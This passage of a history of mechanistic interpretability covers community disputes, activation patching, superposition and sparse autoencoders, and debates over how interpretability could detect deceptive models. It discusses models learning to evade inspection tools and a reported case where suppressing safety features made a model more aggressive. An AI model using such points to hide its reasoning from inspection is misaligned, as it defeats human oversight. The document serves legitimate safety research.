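Commenters also argued that because far more people work on making AI capable than on interpreting it, an openly published paper helps interpretability researchers proportionally more. Others replied that capabilities researchers would also read it and had stronger incentives to use it. One commenter admired Anthropic's transformer research but thought publishing it had been "pretty harmful".

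Much of this disagreement came from different views of how interpretability would succeed. A closed group might succeed if interpretability depends on one great insight, but secrecy would do great damage if it depends on tools that improve because thousands of people use them and report problems. The second view fits these years better. TransformerLens and the free exercises helped the field grow because anyone could use them, and Redwood took up interpretability after Anthropic shared its drafts. But the people who favoured secrecy were mostly worried about what would happen once interpretability worked, and it barely worked in this period, so these examples don't settle whether they were right. There is also no record of what people decided to withhold.

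### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in the *Distill* series that began with *Zoom In*. In posts from 2024, which Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, he recalls a walk, shortly before he left Google, with a senior colleague who had been so put off by saliency maps that he dismissed all interpretability as "bullshit". Olah wanted a name that would persuade such people to reconsider. In 2021 his team at Anthropic gave the term its first explicit definition, comparing the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

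The term soon spread beyond this kind of work. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings, which the table applies to three studies: the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, the 2019 part-of-speech probes, and a 2020 study in which the language researcher Jesse Vig and colleagues intervened on a model's internals to trace gender bias.

| Meaning | Indirect-object circuit | Gender-bias study | Part-of-speech probes |
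|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical: finds causal mechanisms inside the network | Yes | Yes | No |
| Broad technical: examines the network's internals in any way | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural: comes from the mechanistic interpretability community | Yes | No | No |
| Broad cultural: any interpretability research | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Unlike the others, the narrow cultural meaning depends on who did the research rather than on what they did. Vig's study and the indirect-object study both used causal interventions but came from different communities. Some researchers define the term more strictly than any row of the table, requiring a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads would not meet that definition, because they explain how a model copies the next token but not how it recognises a repeating pattern.

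In his 2022 guide for newcomers, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda wrote that the field "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste, without trying to draw a strict technical boundary. The original contrast with saliency maps no longer holds, because researchers who call their work mechanistic now also use gradient-based methods.

### The older community

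Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the confusion to a shift in research from images to text. Around 2020, machine-learning researchers treated image recognition as the core of their subject. Saphra had found that more than three times as many papers at one leading conference that year referred to the main computer vision conference as to any of the language-processing conferences. Among image researchers, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, and the study of circuits was new.

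By 2020 language researchers had gone well beyond probes. They had found individual neurons that tracked sentiment or syntax, and they had debated whether attention weights explain a model's answers. They also had the BlackboxNLP workshop and a dedicated track at ACL, their main conference. The field therefore already had methods and a literature when Olah's team turned to language models in 2021. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that the study of induction heads added to earlier work, which had described attention heads one at a time, by explaining how two work together. But they see most of the new community's goals and methods as a direct continuation of the older field.

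The newcomers often didn't know about earlier interpretability work in language processing. Many came from outside that field, or from outside machine learning, and had taken up interpretability because they feared that AI could cause a catastrophe. Popular beginners' guides started the history of interpretability in 2021 or 2022. As the newcomers' papers began to reach conferences, language researchers complained on Twitter that they were reinventing existing tools. Jacob Andreas joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, who had reviewed the literature on probes, criticised a 2023 paper for ignoring about five years of relevant work, including direct precedents and better baselines.

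These posts show real irritation, but they don't show how often earlier work went uncited. Belinkov's example is also a poor fit, because he was criticising a paper on representation engineering, a way of reading and steering a model's activations. The organisers of a 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability listed that method as a *non-mechanistic* baseline. Both sides were partly at fault. Until ACL relaxed its rules on posting papers online before review in 2024, they discouraged people who were used to publishing quickly. The newcomers may also have taken the language researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

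### Who invented activation patching?

Saphra and Wiegreffe's clearest example is activation patching. In his guide, Nanda credited the technique to a 2022 paper by Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues on how GPT models store facts. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two studies from 2020, Vig's on gender bias and one by Atticus Geiger and colleagues on how language models handle negation. Belinkov co-wrote both Vig's paper and Meng's, so the idea probably passed directly from one to the other. Nanda also classed activation patching as mechanistic but Meng's paper as non-mechanistic, even though the paper used patching to decide where to edit a model.

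Researchers called closely related procedures interchange interventions, causal tracing, activation patching and path patching, so a search for one name would miss papers that used another. Meng and colleagues used the technique to locate facts within the network, and the indirect-object team restricted it to chosen paths through the network. Who gets credit therefore depends partly on whether one means the basic operation or a particular use of it.

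The ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop of 2024 cited the early work by both Vig and Geiger. Two years later, Lan and colleagues cited only Meng's paper when they introduced patching as a way to find circuits. They may have meant to cite a source only for that use of patching. But their paper appeared at ACL, where readers would most expect it to cite the earlier studies.

### Did money and students spread the label?

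By 2024 many language researchers called their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this largely to incentives, in a half-joking passage: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." In footnotes, they note that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, had given millions for mechanistic interpretability. They also quote Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, who had asked people about to start doctorates which subject excited them most. They "overwhelmingly" chose mechanistic interpretability, and Rush did not know why. The pizza refers to student societies at elite universities that discuss AI risk over meals.

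This shows that academics had reasons to adopt the label, but not that they adopted it for those reasons. Saphra and Wiegreffe name no one who changed the description of their work to win a grant or attract a student, and they don't report how many people answered Rush's informal question. Grant records confirm the millions in funding, but they also weaken the argument a little. Open Philanthropy described its 2022 and 2024 grants to Bau's group as support for interpreting large language models, so an established academic could get money without calling the work mechanistic. It seems more likely that academics used the label to attract students, since applicants search for supervisors by topic. Some academics may simply have wanted the newcomers to read their papers. Comparing when researchers adopted the term with when they received grants would help to separate these explanations, but Saphra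 and Wiegreffe did not do this.

They also warned that some of the money could disappear if AI safety researchers lost faith in mechanistic interpretability. They hoped the two communities would be working together by then.

### The move into conferences

The newcomers began to submit to academic conferences in earnest around 2023. Nanda rewrote his study of modular addition for academic readers, which he described as "a bunch of effort". It appeared at a major machine-learning conference that year, as did the indirect-object study. Belinkov invited the newcomers to submit to language-processing conferences, and BlackboxNLP held a panel on the divide between the two communities. Most of the newcomers still preferred general machine-learning conferences or their own workshops.

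In July 2024 the two communities held what the organisers called the first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna. The announcement, *Mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at ICML 2024*, described it as a "lagging indicator" of academic legitimacy. Nanda organised it with academics including Geiger and Mor Geva. Bau and Olah gave talks, and Saphra sat on the panel. The organisers wrote that industry and academia still used slightly different notation and terms for the same things. Reviewers did not know who had written the papers, but the evening social was by invitation only.

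The ICML workshop accepted 93 papers. BlackboxNLP (2024), then in its seventh year, accepted 35 full papers and 18 extended abstracts from 91 submissions. This suggests how quickly the newer community had grown, but the counts aren't directly comparable. BlackboxNLP's full papers were formal publications, whereas the ICML papers were non-archival, meaning they didn't count as formal publications and could still be submitted elsewhere.

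The organisers also tried to keep what had been useful about the forums. They invited negative results, software and tutorials, and asked for cases in which mechanistic methods beat simpler ones in a "fair fight". Third prize went to a critical paper, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. In 2025 the main computer vision conference held a workshop called *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, bringing the label back to the field where Olah had first used it.

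### Calls for stricter standards

The 2024 ICML workshop judged papers on novelty, technical strength and relevance. The call for papers for its successor at NeurIPS 2025 put more weight on whether others could check the results (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, *Reminder*, 2025). Reviewers would assess reproducibility. The organisers welcomed replications and critiques, and said they would reject any paper that played down important limitations.

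Ordinary peer review had not been enough to resolve conflicting findings. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. In 2025 a third paper found that both were partly right but that their methods made the results impossible to compare directly. Lan and colleagues want a shared website where researchers can attach replications, objections and failed experiments to a paper at any time, and trace which later claims depend on it. They compare it to LessWrong with extra functions. *Distill* could also print objections, in its margins, but it failed to sustain the volunteer work that the proposed site would need.

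A second proposal, from Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, is that an interpretation must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive before anyone uses it to judge a model. They imagine a system that translates English into Spanish, where "doctor" needs a grammatical gender. Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the system choose the masculine form might detect doctors, which would suggest bias, or men, which would not. Both explanations fit every training example. Testing a sentence about a man who is not a doctor would distinguish them, but a researcher who never does this could report either explanation with excellent scores.

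Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, looked for a related gap in published work, the failure to discuss the assumptions behind causal claims. These assumptions rule out other explanations of the same measurement. One is that nothing else takes over when researchers remove a component, but the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit showed that this can fail. Lin and Liu examined ten papers from four lines of research. None had a section on such assumptions, and several treated a good score on some test as if it established the cause. A second check, in which two people coded 30 papers, gave the same general picture, though the exact counts depended on the coding rules. The first ten papers were deliberately selected, so they can't show how common the problem is across the field.

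Lin and Liu want authors to state whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption were false. Authors could do this in a few paragraphs, and workshop organisers could require it, as they already require a discussion of limitations.

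## 2022 to 2024: superposition and sparse autoencoders

To trace a circuit, researchers need parts that each have one meaning, but most neurons in language models have several. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Anthropic's researchers had avoided this problem in 2021 by studying transformers without MLP layers. The 2023 paper calls a one-layer transformer with an MLP layer "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand".

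The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can happen and identified when it helps the network. Over the next two years, much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to undo superposition. An SAE is a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

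### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the network needs three features. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activations are the sum of the active features' directions. To recover a feature, the network multiplies the activations by that feature's direction and adds up the products. If only one feature is active, the result is 1 when it is the feature being recovered and −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, when it is either of the others.

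If only the first feature is active, the activations are (1, 0) and the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Many networks already apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and here it gives the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are active together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. ReLU removes the −1, but the readings for both active features are half what they should be. If all three are active, their directions cancel out, and the activations are the same as for an input with no features.

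Both neurons in this layer are polysemantic. The first neuron's activation depends on all three features, and the second's depends on two.

The alternative is to give two features a neuron each and drop the third. Which is better depends on how often features coincide. Let each feature be active with probability p, independently of the others and always at strength 1, and measure the squared error. Dropping a feature costs p on average, because the network misses it whenever it occurs. Packing in all three costs 0.5 when two are active and 3 when all three are, for an average of

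0.5 × 3p²(1 − p) + 3 × p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

If each feature is active half the time, the loss is 0.56 with packing and 0.50 with dropping, so the network does better with two features. If each is active 1% of the time, the loss is 0.00015 with packing and 0.01 with dropping, about 66 times as much. Many features of language are rare; few tokens refer to Martin Luther King, for example.

The threshold matters too. For a network without one, Elhage and colleagues described the loss as roughly the sum of two terms:

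Σ_i I_i (1 − |d_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (d_i · d_j)²

Here I_i is the importance of feature i, and |d_i| is the length of its direction, which is 0 for a feature the network drops. The first term is the loss from features the network fails to represent. The second is the loss from interference, which is overlap between directions. With three features of importance 1 at 120 degrees, the first term is 0 and the second is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. Dropping one feature gives a loss of only 1, so a network without a threshold does not reduce its loss by packing in extra features. With a ReLU, negative interference adds nothing to the loss as long as only one feature is active at a time.

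Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress invented features and recover them. One network had two dimensions for five features of differing importance. When the features were always present, it kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Layers in real models can fit far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

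These experiments show that superposition can occur, but Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" what the results implied for real networks. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Anthropic first tried to prevent superposition by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons still had several meanings. Bricken and colleagues explain this with an example of a model that has a single on-off neuron and four equally likely next tokens, A, B, C and D. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A perfectly but splits its probability equally among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even without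 superposition.

Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They point out that the methods for undoing superposition can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so the success of those methods doesn't prove the hypothesis. In 2026 Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, challenged the hypothesis directly.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

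Since removing superposition had not given neurons single meanings, Anthropic's researchers left the network as it was and searched its activations for the hidden directions. Neuroscientists had studied the same mathematical problem, sparse dictionary learning, in the 1990s, when they asked how the visual cortex might represent images. An SAE is a fast approximate way of solving it. It takes a list x of D activations from one place in a model and calculates F strengths, one for each entry in its dictionary:

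f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

It then tries to rebuild the activations from those strengths:

x̂ = c + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + … + f_F(x) d_F

The first formula is the encoder. The weights w_i determine which pattern of activations entry i responds to, and the offset b_i sets how strong the pattern must be before the entry becomes active. The second formula is the decoder. Each d_i is the entry's direction, with length 1, and c is a constant that the SAE adds every time. F is usually several times larger than D, and sometimes hundreds of times larger. Training adjusts w, b, d and c to reduce the loss

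L = |x − x̂|² + λ (f_1(x) + f_2(x) + … + f_F(x))

averaged over millions or billions of samples. The first part is the squared reconstruction error, summed over the D activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labels, so researchers don't have to know in advance which features to look for. They have to work out afterwards what each entry means.

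The penalty is necessary because there are more directions than activations, so many different combinations of directions can add up to the same activations. It favours combinations with few active entries. Ideally it would count the active entries, but almost any small change to the weights leaves the count the same, so a count provides no gradient for training. The sum of the strengths is a workable substitute. The directions must have a fixed length because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction, without making any entry inactive.

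The SAE's sparsity penalty makes its reconstruction less accurate. Suppose an input has one active feature of true strength 1. The SAE minimises (1 − f)² + λf, where f is its estimate of that strength, and the minimum is at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the estimate is 0.9. The SAE underestimates every feature in this way, an effect known as shrinkage, and at this λ it would miss a lone feature of strength below 0.1. Raising λ leaves fewer active entries for a person to read but makes the reconstruction worse.

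There is also no obviously right value of λ. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) tried many values in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and found a smooth trade-off, with no point at which the dictionary suddenly fitted well. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activations into sparse features.

### The first dictionaries for language models

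Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on two small public models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, mainly on the residual stream. Each run took less than an hour on one graphics card. In their main comparison, the dictionary had twice as many entries as the residual stream had dimensions.

They scored the entries with a method from OpenAI. GPT-4 read five text fragments that strongly activated an entry and wrote a description of it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the entry's activations on ten other fragments. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The first five entries in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The entry for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, and the one with the vague description "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

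On average, SAE entries scored well above single positions in the residual stream, random directions and the directions found by two older statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last one. Cunningham and colleagues used the dictionary to study the task about Mary and John. Patching a few dictionary entries changed the model's answer as much as patching a larger number of directions from one of the older methods.

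Bricken and colleagues studied a single layer in much more depth. They trained SAEs on 8 billion samples from the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, and focused on one with 4,096. They trusted human judgement more than any automatic score, so Adam Jermyn, one of the team, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which was which. Jermyn saw examples from across the range of activations, because a polysemantic neuron can seem to have one meaning if the rater sees only its strongest activations. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not even guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

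One entry responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the entry, and 98% of those that activated it strongly. When the researchers switched the entry off, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. No single neuron was equivalent to the entry. The closest match responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

The team also trained an SAE on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, much as Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency maps on random networks. Many of the entries responded to only one token, and the team could make little sense of the others. This suggests that the features found in the original model came from what it had learned and not just from patterns in the text. Automatic scores may not capture this difference, according to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained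 and Random Transformers* (2025). Much of the later work on SAEs relied on such scores because nobody can rate millions of entries by hand.

### Dictionaries for Claude, GPT-4 and Gemma

Many researchers doubted that the method would carry over from a one-layer transformer to a commercial chatbot. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. Fewer than 300 entries were active on a typical token.

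Templeton and colleagues found entries for famous people, countries and neuroscience. Many entries responded to the same idea in several languages, and some also responded to pictures, although the SAEs were trained only on activations from text. Other entries concerned flaws in computer code, bias, flattery, deception and biological weapons. The researchers warned against reading much into these, because "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying" are different things. For example, a model needs some representation of deception to summarise a spy novel.

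A few weeks later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) presented a dictionary of 16 million entries for OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They replaced the sparsity penalty with TopK, a rule that keeps the k largest strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero. TopK fixes the number of active entries directly, leaves no λ to tune and avoids the shrinkage that the penalty causes.

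Gao and colleagues also tested whether dictionaries contained the features a good dictionary should have. For each of 61 yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it was positive in tone, they looked for the single feature that best predicted the answer. Larger dictionaries generally did better on this test and on most of the others. But descriptions of the features could be misleading. OpenAI's earlier scoring method rated the description "stop" highly for a feature that responded only to phrases like "don't stop" and "can't stop". They expected such errors to become more serious as dictionaries grew and their features became more specific.

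Training these dictionaries was too expensive for most researchers outside companies. In August 2024 Google DeepMind released a free collection of them for its public Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes SAEs for every layer and sub-layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, and for selected layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The release also included standard quality measures for each SAE, a tutorial and an interactive demonstration. The main result was the dictionaries themselves, which DeepMind released to make ambitious safety research easier for others.

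### The Golden Gate Bridge

One of the 34 million features in a sparse autoencoder trained on Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Almost all the text that strongly activated the feature mentioned the bridge, while other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions activated it more weakly. Another Claude model rated how consistent about 1,000 of the activations were with the Golden Gate Bridge, and it gave the strong ones high ratings.

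Anthropic amplified this entry to make "Golden Gate Claude". In the notation above, setting entry i to a chosen strength s means replacing the activations x with

x + (s − f_i(x)) d_i

Everything else in the activations stays the same, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The model then talked about the bridge, which showed that an entry found without labels could causally affect a commercial model in a way that matched the entry's description.

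The demonstration did not show that an SAE was needed. Researchers could already steer a model using two contrasting sets of prompts, and they could have collected such prompts for a subject as easy to specify as a famous bridge. Like any steering, the demonstration also did not reveal how the model ordinarily uses the feature. Templeton and colleagues had chosen the feature because it was straightforward, so the demonstration provides little evidence about a typical entry in the dictionary. It provides no evidence about whether the dictionary includes every feature that matters.

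The effect of changing a feature for a more complicated idea is also hard to predict. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a later experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Mythos's features for security risks and unsafe code. The model became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using those features to recognise dangerous actions and hold back.

### How much the dictionaries left out

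Cunningham and colleagues mention an ambitious hope called "enumerative safety". Researchers would list every feature of a model, understand how the features combine, and on that basis guarantee that the model would not do something dangerous, such as deceive people. That requires a dictionary that leaves nothing important out. To see how much is missing, researchers replace a model's activations at one place with the SAE's reconstruction, let the model finish its computation, and measure how much worse its predictions become. The main studies reported their losses in different ways:

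| Study | Model | Dictionary entries | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M | Not given for this test | Perplexity, before and after | 25 and 40 |
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | 4,096 | Share of the MLP's benefit recovered | 79% |
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | 131,072 | Share of the MLP's benefit recovered | 94.5% |
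| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 to 34 million | Variation in activations explained | At least 65% |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million | Share of loss recovered | 98.2% |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million | Equivalent training compute | 10% |

A perplexity of 25 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens, so a rise to 40 is large. The figure for Claude describes the activations themselves and doesn't measure how the missing part affected the model's answers.

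The two GPT-4 figures describe the same dictionary. The 98.2% is measured against setting all the activations to zero, which wipes out what the earlier layers have calculated and ruins the model's predictions. Almost any reasonable reconstruction would do well by this standard. For example, if a model's loss is normally 2, rises to 12 with zeros and is 2.2 with the reconstruction, the SAE has recovered (12 − 2.2)/(12 − 2), or 98%, of the loss.

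Gao and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter comparison. They measured GPT-4's loss with the dictionary's reconstruction substituted at a single layer, then estimated how much compute it would take to train a language model to the same loss. It was about 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4. By this measure, the substitution loses the improvement from the last 90% of GPT-4's training compute. That improvement could include the more advanced abilities that safety researchers care most about, though the measure does not identify what was lost.

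Larger dictionaries reduce the reconstruction error, but Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy. Their formula for the error also fitted better when it included a term that no increase in dictionary size would remove. Even perfect reconstruction would not guarantee an explanation, because a dictionary large enough to give each input its own entry would reproduce every activation exactly without explaining any of them.

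The errors are also partly systematic. Sharkey and colleagues cite work showing that a simple linear calculation from the original activations can predict much of the error. One possible explanation is that some features are not single directions. What an SAE learns also depends on its training data. In one comparison, SAEs trained on general text had no good dictionary entry for refusing a harmful request, while SAEs trained on chat conversations did. Someone who searched the first kind of dictionary could wrongly conclude that the model had no such feature.

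### Dead, split and absorbed features

Some entries never become active. Templeton and colleagues called an entry dead if it did not respond to any of 10 million tokens. In their smallest dictionary 2% of entries were dead, in the middle one 35%, and in the largest 65%, which left about 12 million working entries out of 34 million. Once some entries account for the common patterns, the others may never receive a useful signal from training. Of all the problems with SAEs, engineering reduced this one most clearly. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead entries to match samples that the SAE reconstructed badly. At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues started each entry's encoder and decoder in the same direction and trained dead entries on the remaining error. As a result, 7% of the GPT-4 dictionary was dead, compared with up to 90% in tests without such measures.

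Feature splitting, in which one entry in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one, is harder to judge. Bricken and colleagues found one entry for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, in their dictionary of 512 entries. They found three in the dictionary of 4,096 and many more in the one of 16,384. One large dictionary had over a hundred entries for the word "the" in different contexts. The researchers thought a small dictionary might serve as a summary of a larger one, in which case the exact size would matter less. But if the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary, no particular number of features would make a list complete.

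Absorption makes an entry unreliable as a detector. In an example from Barez and colleagues, an entry responds to words that start with "s" but not to "short", because a separate entry for "short" also represents its first letter. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Let a and b be perpendicular directions of length 1, with a for "starts with s" and b for everything else about "short". The activations for "short" are a + b. Two separate entries would each have strength 1, for a total of 2. A single entry pointing along a + b reconstructs the same activations with strength √2, or about 1.41. The single entry has a lower penalty and no additional error, so training favors it.

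Someone who looked only at examples that activated the "starts with s" entry would see nothing wrong, since all of them would start with "s". Researchers can find the gaps by comparing the entry with a probe trained for the same property, but this requires labelled examples. An entry for deception could have the same problem. It might activate on many kinds of lie but not on one kind that had its own entry, and researchers would have no labelled examples of a kind they had not thought of.

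Training an SAE twice on the same activations can also produce two different dictionaries. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the features stay the same when only the random starting point changes. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare ones vary. Bricken and colleagues had found a close match for their Arabic feature in a second transformer (correlation 0.91), but script is an unusually well-defined property. The instability weakens any claim that rests on one feature, because a feature that appears in only one dictionary may be a product of the training run instead of something the model uses.

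### Why so much work went into SAEs

Anthropic's papers changed what other groups worked on, and those groups' work also shaped Anthropic's. *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared in September 2022. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge responded with an interim report on the Alignment Forum, which proposed SAEs as a way to take features out of superposition. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues built on that report in 2023, and Bricken and colleagues then chose a similar SAE after trying several older methods. OpenAI used Bricken's version as its starting point. Cunningham, whom the MATS training programme had supported during the 2023 study, co-authored Anthropic's May 2024 paper on Claude 3 Sonnet.

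Making SAEs work on large models had been "a major priority" for Anthropic's interpretability team for the eight months before that paper. The Transformer Circuits Thread lists further notes on improving SAEs from 2024 and 2025. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues described dictionary learning as the most popular way of breaking networks into parts without labels.

Much of this work went into the tool itself. Barez and colleagues survey a long series of variants, including these:

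| Variant | What it changes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Gated SAE | Decides separately whether an entry is active and how strongly | Reduce shrinkage |
| JumpReLU SAE | Learns a threshold for each entry and leaves strengths above it unchanged | Reconstruct better with the same number of active entries |
| TopK SAE | Keeps the k largest strengths for each token | Set sparsity directly |
| Batch TopK SAE | Shares the limit across a batch of tokens | Allow more entries on complicated inputs |
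| Transcoder | Predicts an MLP's output from its input | Describe what the layer does and not just what it contains |
| Crosscoder | Reconstructs several layers together | Follow a feature through the model |

Improving the trade-off between error and sparsity was an obvious target for researchers, but Barez and colleagues warn that doing so does not reliably make an SAE more useful. They also found that new designs appeared faster than anyone could properly study the old ones. Many comparisons did not check whether two designs differed more than two runs of the same design. New proposals continued to appear, including *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026), which cites gated, Batch TopK and other variants.

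Shared dictionaries brought in more people. Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up what activates an SAE's entries, opened to SAE researchers in March 2024 and hosted the Gemma Scope demonstration. Another group released Llama Scope for one of Meta's models. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), Google's second collection, Gemma Scope 2, covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Researchers could now apply a finished dictionary to their own questions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites studies that used SAEs to remove knowledge from models, find features specific to one language, filter training data and improve document search. But most of the evidence about how SAEs behave came from the Gemma and Llama families, so the choice of which models got dictionaries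 also influenced which models people studied.

The role of funding is harder to judge. Astral Codex Ten writes that tens of millions of dollars "poured into the field" after the 2023 results, but gives no source. The stated purposes of the main interpretability grants on public record from 2021 to 2024 do not mention SAEs. Cunningham and colleagues thank the Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and MATS for supporting individual authors, OpenAI for model credits, and the cloud company CoreWeave for computing power. This support helped them do the study, but there is no sign that any of these funders asked for SAEs. Company spending probably mattered more for the large dictionaries, but none of the three companies published what theirs cost.

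SAEs also suited the way the field worked. A student could train a small one in an hour, measure the result and publish an improvement, while a company could apply the same method to its largest model. SAEs also gave researchers features to inspect, which earlier statistical methods seldom did. These advantages did not show that SAEs were better than simpler methods for practical safety tasks. In October 2024, Anthropic published a preliminary comparison of harmful-content classifiers that used SAE features with ones that used raw activations, and Google DeepMind compared SAEs with simple probes in 2025.

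## 2022 to 2025: the dispute over whether interpretability makes AI safer

Sparse autoencoders gave researchers millions of features to inspect, but researchers disagreed about how inspecting them would prevent a catastrophe. Neel Nanda, then at Anthropic, had gathered possible answers in March 2022. His *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) contains 19 theories of how interpretability research could reduce the risks from AI. Several came from Olah's 2019 routes to safety. Nanda wrote the list in one to three hours and warned that many of the theories overlapped.

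### What each theory needs

The theories differ in how much understanding they require:

| What the tools must provide | Theories from the list |
|---|---|
| Complete or nearly complete understanding | Audit a finished model and release it only if it is safe; extract a model's knowledge without letting it act; train against a tool too good to fool |
| Reliable detection of deception | Check a finished model for deception; catch bad aims early in training; let rival developers verify each other's systems |
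| Useful partial insight | Find out why a model gave a bad answer; look for real examples of predicted dangers; foresee sudden changes in ability; show other researchers how little they understand |

Nanda saw detecting deception as a much easier goal than a full audit. He thought researchers might manage it by examining random parts of a model, and he considered it a fallback in case interpretability proved harder than he hoped.

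A small discussion group rated the theories out of 10, though Nanda described the ratings as off-the-cuff. Speeding up other alignment research, which needed only partial insight, came first, followed by detecting deception and auditing a finished model. Extracting a model's knowledge came 17th, and trust between developers came last.

Auditing was the most disputed of the highly rated theories. In the comments on the list, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, objected that auditing a safe model changes nothing, and that if an audit finds a model dangerous, its developer holds it back and someone else releases a similar one. Charlie Steiner, another researcher, added that finding a fault helps only developers who understand it well enough to fix it, because simply training the model again would probably produce the same fault.

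Shah preferred to use the tools during training, to steer a model away from deception before it became good at it. Nanda feared that this would teach the model to evade the tools. He had more hope for auditing finished models, because a model gets no feedback on how its thoughts look when inspected. He compared it to a person whose mind is being read by aliens and who has no idea how to hide a thought from them. A commenter replied that the model might be much cleverer than its inspectors, so the aliens in the comparison should be five-year-olds. A year later Shah decided he had undersold audits, because developers who know that a rival checks its models thoroughly may feel less pressure to race.

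### Few uses and hand-picked examples

In early 2023 Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, published a series of posts called "The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence", which he later discussed on the podcast AXRP (2023). He thought researchers should judge interpretability as engineers judge any tool, by whether it does a job better than the alternatives. That August, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught AI safety courses, drew on many of Casper's points in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). Segerie wrote that he had deliberately made some claims too strong to start an argument, and that some people should still work on interpretability.

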